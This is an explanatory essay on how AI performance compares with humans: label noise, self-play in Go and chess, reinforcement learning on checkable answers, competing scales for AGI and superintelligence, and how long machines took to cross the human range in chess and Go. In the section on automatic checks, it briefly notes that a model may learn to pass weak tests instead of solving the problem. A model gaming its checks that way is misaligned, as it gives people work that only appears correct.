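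Because of this disagreement, a system can outscore people without being any better at the task. In his letter *Data-Centric AI Development*, Ng imagines transcribers who write the same hesitation as "um" 70% of the time and "erm" 30% of the time. Two of them chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A system that always writes "um" agrees with the answer key 70% of the time, so it scores 12 points above human level.

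Ng's solution is to improve the labels. *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* describes inspectors who agree about scratches shorter than 1 mm or longer than 3 mm but disagree about those in between. If they all adopt a cutoff of 1.5 mm, human scores go up, and the system has a clearer rule to learn and learns it faster. In this simple example, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*m* with inconsistent labels and 1/*m* with consistent ones, where *m* is the number of training examples. A hundred times as many examples would cut the error to about a tenth with inconsistent labels, but to about a hundredth with consistent ones. Some of the slowdown near human level may therefore come from poor labels, which engineers can fix.

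Better labels can also come from sources other than people judging the same input. For example, a person labeling an X-ray for cancer may have the patient's biopsy results. A system trained on those labels could learn to find signs in the image that radiologists miss.

### Learning from results

Ng's examples of tasks on which machines already beat people include predicting movie ratings, estimating delivery times and deciding whether to approve loans. Companies can later record the outcomes, such as the rating a viewer gave, when a delivery arrived or whether a borrower repaid. A system can learn from these outcomes even if people can't predict them well, so human skill doesn't limit the quality of the labels.

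Games provide results much faster, and in 2017 DeepMind used those results to train a Go program without any human examples. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to predict experts' moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned that expert data may "impose a ceiling" on systems that learn to copy it. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, knew only the rules and began by playing random moves.

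AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network estimated how promising each move was and which player would win. A search program used those estimates to explore possible continuations, running 1,600 simulations per move, and usually chose better moves than the network alone would have. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search program's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better moves to learn from. Supervised learning needs people to supply answers better than the system's own, but AlphaGo Zero got them from its search.

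After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0. DeepMind trained a larger version for 40 days, over 29 million games. It won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

The most direct test of Ng's account comes from Silver and colleagues, who used human games to train a network with the same design as their self-taught program. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves and was the stronger player at first. The self-taught program, which learned from results, overtook it within 24 hours and became much stronger.

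Human data imposes a ceiling only on systems that do nothing but imitate people. AlphaGo Master used human data, but it later learned from results too and became far stronger than any professional.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to three games. They trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random play, and used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours and the shogi program Elmo in less than two, though with that much hardware these were not small amounts of practice. The fully trained copies then played 100 games against each opponent:

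| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days | 60 | – | 40 |

Chess didn't fit the expected slowdown well, even before self-play. Stockfish relied on features that grandmasters had designed, and it was already far better than any person. According to Silver and colleagues, chess programs of that kind had improved steadily for two decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Programmers could test a change by having the program play games, without needing a grandmaster to judge it.

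Human performance is also a poor estimate of the best possible play in chess. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. A program that matched Carlsen could still improve a great deal.

### Answers a computer can check

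A computer can often check work in mathematics and programming. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A language model tries a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable subjects.

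Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They gave it no human examples of reasoning during this training because they thought imitation would cap its performance at the level of the examples. They rewarded correct final answers and a required format, and left the model to find its own way of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human contestant's score.

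The method still depended on people for questions with known answers. A proof checker removes that requirement. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe training DeepMind's AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. AlphaProof first learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. Next it tried to prove or disprove about 80 million statements, which another model had produced by translating roughly a million ordinary problems into Lean. Some translations were inaccurate but still gave AlphaProof valid statements to practice on, and nobody had to know beforehand whether a statement was true.

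At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a geometry program, it earned a silver-medal score, although it took days of computation, far longer than the contestants had. The best contestants scored higher, but the training method was not limited to their level, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle.

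Automatic checks also have limits. A program can pass a weak set of tests without being correct, so a model may learn to pass the tests instead of solving the problem. Checkers can also reject good work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a correct answer in an unexpected format.

Progress can also stall when a problem is too hard. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, identifies the main difficulty as searching a huge number of possible responses when rewards are rare. If every attempt fails, the model learns little about which came closest. AlphaProof got around this on some problems by practicing on easier or more general variants, which raised its success rate on two sets of competition problems 15 percentage points above what a long search alone achieved. This slowdown depends on how hard the problem is for the machine, so it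 could come well before human level or long after it.

### Where progress should still slow

Progress is most likely to slow on tasks where people supply the answers and already perform nearly as well as possible, such as recognizing cats in clear photographs. Learning from results wouldn't help much on these tasks because there is hardly any error left to remove.

A slowdown near human level is also plausible for writing, advice and other work that people have to judge. When Guo and colleagues gave an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1 a round of training focused on reasoning, its AIME score rose from 59% to 74%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which replies users would prefer, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%. A later round that included general tasks and human preferences raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6%. These results show that skill gained from checkable problems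 carried over only weakly to tasks without a clear right answer, and that human judgments were still useful there. Neither test compared the model with the best human writers, so the results don't show a slowdown at human level. People can often recognize a better essay than they could write themselves, so a model trained on their preferences might surpass them as writers. Improving the model further would become harder once people could no longer tell which of two essays was better.

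Medicine and lending fall between these cases. A system can learn from biopsy results and loan repayments even where experts are wrong, so human skill sets no firm limit. But a biopsy requires a patient and a loan can take years to repay, while AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days. Progress beyond human level in medicine and lending may be slow just because results take a long time to arrive.

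## How do the published scales divide the path?

Machine-learning textbooks follow progress one task at a time. Several safety researchers and policy bodies have also published scales to describe how far AI has come overall. The scales share a few terms, mainly "narrow", "general" and "superhuman", but they measure different things, so a chess program can reach the top of one scale and not qualify for the lowest step of another.

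### Google DeepMind's levels

A group at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 that several later texts have borrowed. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system's performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, separately from its generality. Six levels of performance and two of generality give twelve boxes:

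| Level | Compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
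| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaZero, Stockfish, the protein-folding program AlphaFold | None yet; this would be ASI |

The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system's general rating is the highest level it reaches on most of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall.

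The scale rests on six principles, which the group drew from a review of nine earlier definitions of AGI:

- **Capabilities, not processes.** A system doesn't have to think as people do, or be conscious.
- **Generality and performance.** Doing many things badly isn't enough, and neither is doing one thing well.
- **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones.** Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
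- **Potential, not deployment.** A system that could do a job counts even if the law keeps anyone from using it.
- **Ecological validity.** Tests should use real tasks that people value, even when a computer can't easily score them.
- **A path, not a single endpoint.** The model here is the set of levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

None of the six includes cost, so a machine far more expensive than a human worker would still count. Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Morris and colleagues separate autonomy from capability because people may choose to give a very capable system little autonomy. A learner driver, for instance, might still need a car with no automation.

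Some of the placements are odd. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but sits at Level 0, because the group doesn't count it as AI. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but gets only Level 4. The group doesn't explain why, though people drew some later matches against computers, so one victory may not have shown that no human could compete. DALL-E 2 is rated Expert because its pictures are better than "most people are able to draw", but under the scale's own rule, the group should have compared it with people who can draw.

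The term "skilled adults" is also vague. For writing in English, it means adults who are literate and fluent in the language, which includes most adults in an English-speaking country, so a chatbot could be Competent at writing and still write worse than nearly every journalist. For more specialized work, the levels have a gap. A system at the 40th percentile of radiologists would be far better than an untrained person, but it would still be placed in the level for systems "somewhat better than an unskilled human".

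A bigger problem is that nobody can apply the general column without a list of tasks and a pass mark, and Morris and colleagues supply neither. They acknowledge this and list the open questions, including whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required. They leave the list to others because the work is extremely complex and needs people from many disciplines and organizations. They also think no finished list is possible, and propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks.

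"Levels of AGI" defines its levels by performance on "most" tasks, but later suggests that the required share will be very high, though probably below 100%, since people are uneven too. A system that was Competent at 60% of tasks would meet the first standard but not the second. In practice, it is easier to use the scale to show that a system hasn't reached a level than to show that it has. A critic only has to find things that people typically can do and the system can't, while a supporter has to show that the remaining failures are too unusual to matter.

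The group revised the paper in September 2025. It renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the example systems from 2023. A note on AGI definitions by METR, which evaluates AI models, repeats the rating of ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging AGI. Both are product names, and their owners keep replacing the underlying models, so the rating can go out of date without anyone noticing. DeepMind has since published a separate measurement framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, arguing that existing efforts lacked breadth and sound comparisons with people.

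### Types that overlap

Dan Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), uses names instead of numbers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and wrote the book for university students. It lists five types of AI in rough order of intelligence, generality and potential impact:

1. **Narrow AI** performs specific tasks, sometimes better than people.
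2. **Artificial general intelligence** performs many cognitive tasks across several domains. Some people add that it must do so at a human or superhuman level.
3. **Human-level AI** could do every task that people can do.
4. **Transformative AI** changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
5. **Artificial superintelligence** surpasses people at virtually all intellectual tasks.

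Hendrycks warns that the five types do not form a "neat gradation", because systems differ in both skill and generality. Transformative AI fits the order worst because it is defined by its effects, not its abilities. A narrow system that made clean energy very cheap could transform society without matching people at anything else, while a superintelligence might change little for years as businesses and governments learned to use it. Transformative AI, the fourth type, could therefore arrive before the second or after the fifth.

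The third type, human-level AI, is also ambiguous. Some definitions require it to cost less than a human worker, and some people apply the term only to cognitive tasks. Hendrycks reprints the DeepMind table as one way to separate skill from generality, but says that the rest of the book won't stick to its terms. He would rather ask when AI will acquire a particular ability. For example, AI might be able to help make a biological weapon long before it can do all the housework, and a government could learn nothing about either ability from a date for "AGI".

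This is sensible advice for anyone worried about a specific danger, but following it means giving up on measuring overall progress. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) returns to that problem. It sets a single standard, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and breaks it down into abilities that testers can score. This settles which person the machine has to match, but the scale doesn't extend past that person's level.

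The business scholars Andreas Kaplan and Michael Haenlein use only three stages: narrow, general and super. A general system has ability in several areas and can solve problems that nobody designed it for. A superintelligent one is capable in every area, including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. These stages are easy to remember, but "several areas" is such a loose requirement that the middle stage covers every system between a modest chatbot and a machine that rivals the best scientists.

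### Percentages of people and tasks

The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook, turns the DeepMind table into a graph. In its chapter *Intelligence*, one axis is the percentage of skilled people that a system outperforms and the other is the percentage of cognitive tasks on which it does so. Superintelligence is the upper-right corner, where a system outperforms 100% of people on nearly 100% of tasks. The chapter also gives coordinates for other systems and stages:

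| System or stage | People outperformed | Cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 100% | About 0.01% |
| GPT-4 | About 50% | "Perhaps 15-20%" |
| Transformative AI, one example | 60% | 50% |
| Transformative AI, another example | 99% | 20% |
| Human-level AI | 99% | Most non-physical tasks |

The figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is best read as a guess rather than a measurement, because the chapter gives no test, list of tasks or source for it. The chapter's examples, basic writing and coding, closely resemble those that Morris and colleagues gave for Competent performance, but Morris and colleagues attached no percentage to theirs.

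Measuring these percentages would require a count of all cognitive tasks. If AlphaZero's 0.01% represents one task, chess, then the full list has 10,000 tasks and GPT-4's share is between 1,500 and 2,000 of them. Counting translation between each pair of 100 languages as a separate task in each direction would add 9,900 tasks. If GPT-4 translated well enough in all of them, its share would jump from 15% to 57% (11,400 out of 19,900), although it had learned nothing new. The chapter argues for precise definitions by pointing out that "it moved 5" means nothing without a unit. "30% of cognitive tasks" has the same problem because it doesn't define what counts as one task.

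A single point also leaves out most of what a system can do. The chapter notes that GPT-4 matched or slightly beat unskilled people on a wider range of tasks than the 15–20%. An accurate picture would be a curve showing, for each percentile, how many tasks the system does at that standard. Two systems' curves can cross, as when one system might beat 90% of people on 30% of tasks while another beats 60% of people on 70% of tasks, and the graph alone doesn't show which is further along. The chapter uses this pair to argue that different combinations may call for different safety measures, which is reasonable and doesn't require ranking them.

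### Experts with a time limit

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, measures ability by time. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a 2023 blog post, Ngo defines a *t*-AGI as a system that outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time *t* to finish. The steps are:

| *t* | Tasks on which the system must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognizing objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
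| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, common-sense reasoning, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Writing insightful essays, negotiating business deals, developing apps, running experiments |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, making scientific discoveries |
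| 1 year | Basically everything |

The time limit applies only to the people. A system that needs a week to beat an expert's one-hour answer still counts, and Ngo sets aside how much computing power it uses. Ngo chose time because staying coherent over a long task is hard for machines and people alike. Developers also have less data on long tasks, and training on them takes more time and computing power.

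One reader challenged the idea by pointing out that the physicist Ed Witten can give one-second answers about string theory that were far beyond the AI of the day, because he spent years building up the intuitions behind them. Ngo replied that questions chosen to fit what one expert has studied aren't a fair comparison. The same reader objected that month-long tasks differ enormously. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor both take a person a month, but only the second requires building up new concepts. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all such tasks at once, and predicted only that it would master them closer together than people might otherwise expect.

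Someone else doubted that one year covers everything, since it takes much longer to become a surgeon or learn higher mathematics from scratch. The post argues that people can almost always break long projects into parts that don't require the whole context. That works fairly well for a large piece of software, but less well for a surgeon's training, where each year depends on what the student learned in earlier years.

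Ngo thought in 2023 that existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to 1-minute AGIs. In mid-2025, the web page *What is the t-AGI framework?* rated existing systems as 1-minute AGIs "close to" 1-hour AGIs. It also says that *t* doubles every seven months and that 1-hour AGI is a few years off. At that rate, going from a minute to an hour takes about six doublings, or nearly three and a half years, which seems too long to call "close". The doubling time comes from METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete at a stated success rate. A model can complete hour-long tasks in one field without beating most experts in most fields, so METR's doubling time doesn't directly apply to t-AGI.

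### Human equivalence as the top step

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization best known in education for its PISA tests of 15-year-olds, has no single overall score. In June 2025 the OECD published five-level scales for nine kinds of ability. Level 1 covers things that AI has done for a long time, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. Experts rated the best systems available in November 2024:

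- **Level 3:** language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision.
- **Level 2:** social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence.

The ratings cluster at levels 2 and 3 because the OECD's experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels of each scale and what it hadn't at the upper ones. A score of 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is 60% of the way to human ability, and the steps within a scale aren't necessarily equal.

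These scales also treat narrow excellence very differently from DeepMind's. Some older rule-based programs score 2 for problem solving, although they are superhuman at planning logistics. According to OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025), language models scored only 1 because they were brittle and made things up. The difficulty of a problem within its field has little effect on the score. Level 2 systems solve problems stated in a field's usual technical terms, and level 3 systems solve those stated in everyday language. The upper levels require common sense, social understanding and the ability to notice a problem in a messy situation.

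The scales differ in which humans they use as the standard. On the OECD vision scale, level 5 matches ordinary human sight. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population, with a good wedding speech as one example, and level 5 requires work on a par with "world-class human creators". The examples can also be much easier than the descriptions they illustrate. At level 5 for metacognition, a system has to manage long-term tasks and complicated trade-offs, but the example is an assistant that finds a file named something like "eclipse" and emails it to Jason. An AI agent of late 2026 can do that, but it is much harder to tell whether it also meets the description.

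The OECD released the indicators as a trial version, asked researchers to dispute the ratings, and admitted that the scales are inconsistent about when AI will stop inventing facts. A later OECD technical report responds to early feedback and adds a draft scale for consciousness. The first ratings left out the "reasoning" models that appeared in 2025, which the OECD planned to rate in an update in early 2026.

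The OECD's purpose for the scales helps explain their top level. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the AI ratings with the abilities that each occupation requires. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that depend on judgment, responsibility and understanding other people. An employer deciding whether a machine can do a job doesn't need to know how far it could surpass people, but someone studying superintelligence does, and the scales don't cover that range.

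### Past the best human

DeepMind's scale has a superhuman level, but percentiles can't divide it further because no system can outperform more than 100% of people. AlphaZero won its match against Stockfish without losing a game, yet both programs are at Level 5. A general system slightly better than the best specialist in every field would likewise share a level with one that was vastly better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superhuman system might also do things no person can do, such as communicating with animals. Every human scores zero on such a task, so a system that managed it once, badly, would already be at Level 5.

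It is also hard to show that a system has reached the top level. A system at exactly the 99th percentile of skilled people would have about a 37% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of beating 100 of them chosen at random. Testers would need about 300 people to bring that chance below 5%. In chess, the best players are well known and a program can play them, but nobody keeps a world ranking of people who summarize reports or calm angry customers.

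Encyclopedia lists of AI achievements often use five classes, including one above super-human. A system is sub-human if it does worse than most people, par-human if it does about as well as most, high-human if it does better than most, super-human if it does better than all, and optimal if no better performance is possible. The optimal class doesn't depend on comparison with people, and it suits games such as checkers, where programmers have worked out perfect play. But an optimal system is not always superhuman. Many people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a perfect program is no better than they are. The class is also hard to apply to essays or business plans, because nobody knows what an optimal one would be.

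*Clarifying and predicting AGI* extends the scale by adding people. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people who work together on a task for time *t*, and Ngo thinks of superintelligence as roughly a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. This is the only one of these scales with numbered steps above the best individual. The steps are informative for tasks where extra people help, such as writing a large program or running many experiments. They are much less informative in chess, where a million amateurs voting on moves wouldn't beat the champion, so a program only slightly better than the champion might outplay a group of almost any size. The highest steps are also impossible to test, since nobody can organize all of humanity to work on a task for a year.

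Others draw only one line above the best human. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, separates a system that can do roughly all intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level from one that outperforms "collective human expertise". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar distinction in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to their book about the danger of superhuman AI. They call an AI superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and finding out what is true, though a few top people might still beat it at a few tasks. They call it a superintelligence if it is so far ahead that no individual or group can compete with it in any domain of practical importance.

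Yudkowsky and Soares require a "superhuman" system to have a much wider range of abilities than Morris and colleagues do, who apply the word to a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky and Soares also require the system to have whatever "spark of generality" separates humans from chimpanzees. They don't claim to know what that spark is, and no performance test can check for it. Someone could accept that a machine beat experts across many fields and still deny that it was superhuman in this sense, arguing that it had memorized a great many shallow patterns.

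Yudkowsky and Soares usually avoid "human-level" because it could mean several things. They point out that there was no exact day when computers began to play human-level chess, and that computers had already reached that level by the time one beat the world champion. They use "superhuman" and "superintelligent" mostly interchangeably, and separate them mainly to argue that an AI could cause human extinction while only somewhat smarter than people. A rough definition is enough for that argument, but it would be much less useful to a regulator who had to decide whether a particular model had crossed from one category to the other.

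### Three systems on eight scales

The differences are easiest to see with particular systems. The chess engine in the table is AlphaZero, and the chatbot is GPT-4 or a close relative. Their entries follow published ratings where these exist. The OECD rating is for GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4. The last column applies the wording of each scale to the frontier models of late 2026. These models can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. The entries in that column are judgments, and most are debatable.

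| Scale | Chess engine | 2023 chatbot | Late-2026 frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's levels | Level 5, narrow | Level 1, general | Level 2 or 3, general |
| Hendrycks's five types | Narrow AI | AGI on the loosest reading | AGI, but not human-level AI |
| Atlas graph | 100% of people, 0.01% of tasks | 50% of people, 15–20% of tasks (a guess) | Higher on both axes; no sound figure |
| *t*-AGI | Doesn't qualify | 1 second | About 1 hour; longer in software and mathematics |
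| Encyclopedia classes | Super-human at chess | A different class for each task | A different class for each task, some super-human |
| Kaplan and Haenlein | Narrow | General | General |
| OECD indicators | Creativity 3 | Language 3, creativity 2, problem solving 1 | Too recent for the 2024 ratings |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Neither superhuman nor superintelligent | Neither | Superhuman disputed; not superintelligent |

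AlphaZero's rating varies the most across the scales. It reaches the superhuman level on DeepMind's scale and in the encyclopedia classes, which rate it on the games it plays. Ngo requires a system to beat experts at most cognitive tasks, so AlphaZero, which can't answer a trivia question, isn't even a 1-second AGI. The OECD rates AlphaZero above language models for creativity because it found strategies that surprised people. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes it because its abilities are too narrow.

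For the 2023 chatbot, the argument is mostly about the word "general". Kaplan and Haenlein's middle stage requires ability in several areas and some success with unforeseen problems, and GPT-4 had both. Morris and colleagues also call it AGI, but they label it "Emerging AGI" and say that "Competent AGI" is closer to what most earlier writers meant. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that such chatbots already were AGI because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues agreed with them about what the chatbots could do, but answered that a system that can do mathematics but often gets it wrong isn't general enough.

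The late-2026 model is the hardest to place. It very probably does better than the median skilled adult on most written tasks, which would make it Competent AGI, and there is a fair case for rating it Expert. A tester who gave much weight to learning a new job over several months might rate it lower, and without an agreed list of tasks, neither rating would be wrong. Ngo's scale has a similar problem, because a model may be able to handle a day's work in programming but much less in negotiation, while the definition requires one value of *t* that holds for most tasks.

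The scales differ most in how they rate the mathematical proofs. On the encyclopedia's classes, proving a conjecture that nobody else could prove is super-human. In Ngo's terms, the model has beaten a large group of experts who had decades to work on the problem, so both *t* and *n* are very high, but only for one kind of task. On DeepMind's scale, the proofs don't change the model's general level, which depends on most tasks rather than the best few. On the OECD's problem-solving scale, proving the conjecture is evidence for level 2, because a conjecture written in mathematical notation is a problem stated in the usual terms of its field.

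## How long have machines taken to pass from beginner to better than any human?

Most of the published scales have no dates, so they don't show how long a machine takes to get from one level to the next. The history of AI gives a partial answer for single tasks. The human range on a task runs from a beginner's performance to the best human performance, and the crossing time is the number of years machines took to get from the bottom of that range to above the top. The crossing time was about half a century in chess and about three years in a photo-labeling contest.

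Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom expected AI with general ability to cross the human range very quickly, and AI Impacts has collected case studies that bear on their argument.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky set out the idea in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In everyday life, people picture a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky drew a longer scale that extended far to the right, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, and differ only by "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

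*What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes at length a 2015 talk in which Bostrom turned the diagram into a forecast. In his forecast, researchers work for many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", he said, referring to the physicist.

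The forecast depends on three premises: that human brains differ very little in design compared with the differences between species, that engineers can reproduce a small difference in design with little work, and that they don't slow down much when they reach the human range. Few people would dispute the first premise, so the argument has mostly been about the other two.

### Slow rocket cars

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2015) argues that the similarity of human brains does not mean it would be easy to engineer an AI from the level of the least capable human to that of the most capable. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design of a fast one, so a mechanic could fix it in an afternoon.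 Someone who builds a car from scratch and matches the slowest of them can't assume it will soon match the fastest, because getting from the first cars to a rocket car might take two centuries.

A less able person may likewise have Einstein's brain design with more faults in it. An engineer whose machine performs as well as that person doesn't have that design, so can't improve the machine just by repairing faults. Grace adds the extreme case of a dead person, whose brain closely resembles a living one. Machines passed the dead person's level of performance long ago without then advancing quickly through the levels of living people.

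Another reason to expect people to vary in intelligence is that harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them. If many of them reduce intelligence, people will differ whether brains are easy or hard to improve by design, so an engineer can learn very little from the variation. Grace allows that an engineer could learn more if the harm from a single mutation matched the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

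Grace's reply weakens the case for a fast crossing without showing that the crossing must be slow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites differences in people's performance as evidence that the range is wide. In a 1957 study of scientists, the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100. These people were already better than most at their subjects, so the range across the whole population must be wider. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the median practitioner of many mental tasks is often close to a complete beginner.

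These comparisons measure results, while Yudkowsky's diagram is about brain design. A mouse would score zero on the Putnam, as a third of the students do, so the test can't distinguish between them. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody has a measure of intelligence that works across all possible minds, and that some of the tenfold differences may come from training rather than general ability. The history of machines is more useful here because it records how long engineers took.

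### Chess and the Elo scale

Chess has one of the longest records, and players have a common scale for it. An Elo rating is a score computed from game results, in which the gap between two players predicts how often each wins. If a player's rating is *d* points above an opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead gives about 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

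After each game, a player's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score, and *K* is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With *K* at 20, beating someone rated 400 points higher adds about 18 points, and beating someone rated 400 points lower adds about 2. A given gap implies the same expected score anywhere on the scale, so a player rated 1200 should do as well against one rated 800 as a player rated 2800 does against one rated 2400. But the scale only measures the chance of winning, so programmers might find one 400-point gain much harder to achieve than another.

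AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the passage from beginner to better than any human from 1957 to 2006, about 49 years. It sets the human range at 800, for a beginner, to 2882, the highest rating any person had reached, achieved by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. The 1957 date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec that shows a machine at about 800, though Moravec doesn't appear to give a source for it. In 2006, a Swedish list of computer ratings put the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts didn't use Deep Blue's victory in 1997 as the end date because winning one match doesn't show that a machine is the stronger player overall.

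Chess programs took 49 years to cross the 2,082 rating points between a beginner and Carlsen's peak, an average gain of about 42 points a year. A program rated 42 points above the previous year's program should score about 0.56 points per game against it, which is a modest improvement for a year's work. At that pace, machines would have needed about 16 years to get from beginner to 1500, the rating AI Impacts cites for an average player, and another 33 to pass Carlsen's peak.

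The average doesn't show whether progress was steady, because it depends only on the start and end points. It also combines the effects of better programming and faster hardware. Different start and end points would change the length of the crossing. A different graph, by L. Stephen Coles, puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which would make the crossing at least 56 years. Keeping the original start but ending with Deep Blue would make it 40. Comparing computer ratings with those of human tournament players adds uncertainty, because Elo gaps predict results only if both lists use the same scale. But none of these choices would shorten the crossing from decades to a few years.

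Machines didn't slow down after passing people. The best rating on the Swedish list rose 656 points in 14 years, or about 47 a year, to reach 3558 by July 2020. This fits the explanation that progress need not slow near human level when a system can learn from the results of games.

### Go, draughts and StarCraft

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to better than any human. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, but early programs had no ratings because they didn't play in tournaments. Grace therefore relies on informed guesses, partly by the Go programmer David Fotland, that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. They may have reached that level years earlier.

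The period ends in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Three games were too few to prove that it was stronger than Ke, so Grace adds a second step based on AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced that October. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke. If that earlier version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half. An 89% score corresponds to an Elo lead of about 363 points, so AlphaGo Zero would have been at least Ke's equal even if the earlier version had been that much weaker than him. The calculation assumes that a program's lead over another program carries over to games against people.

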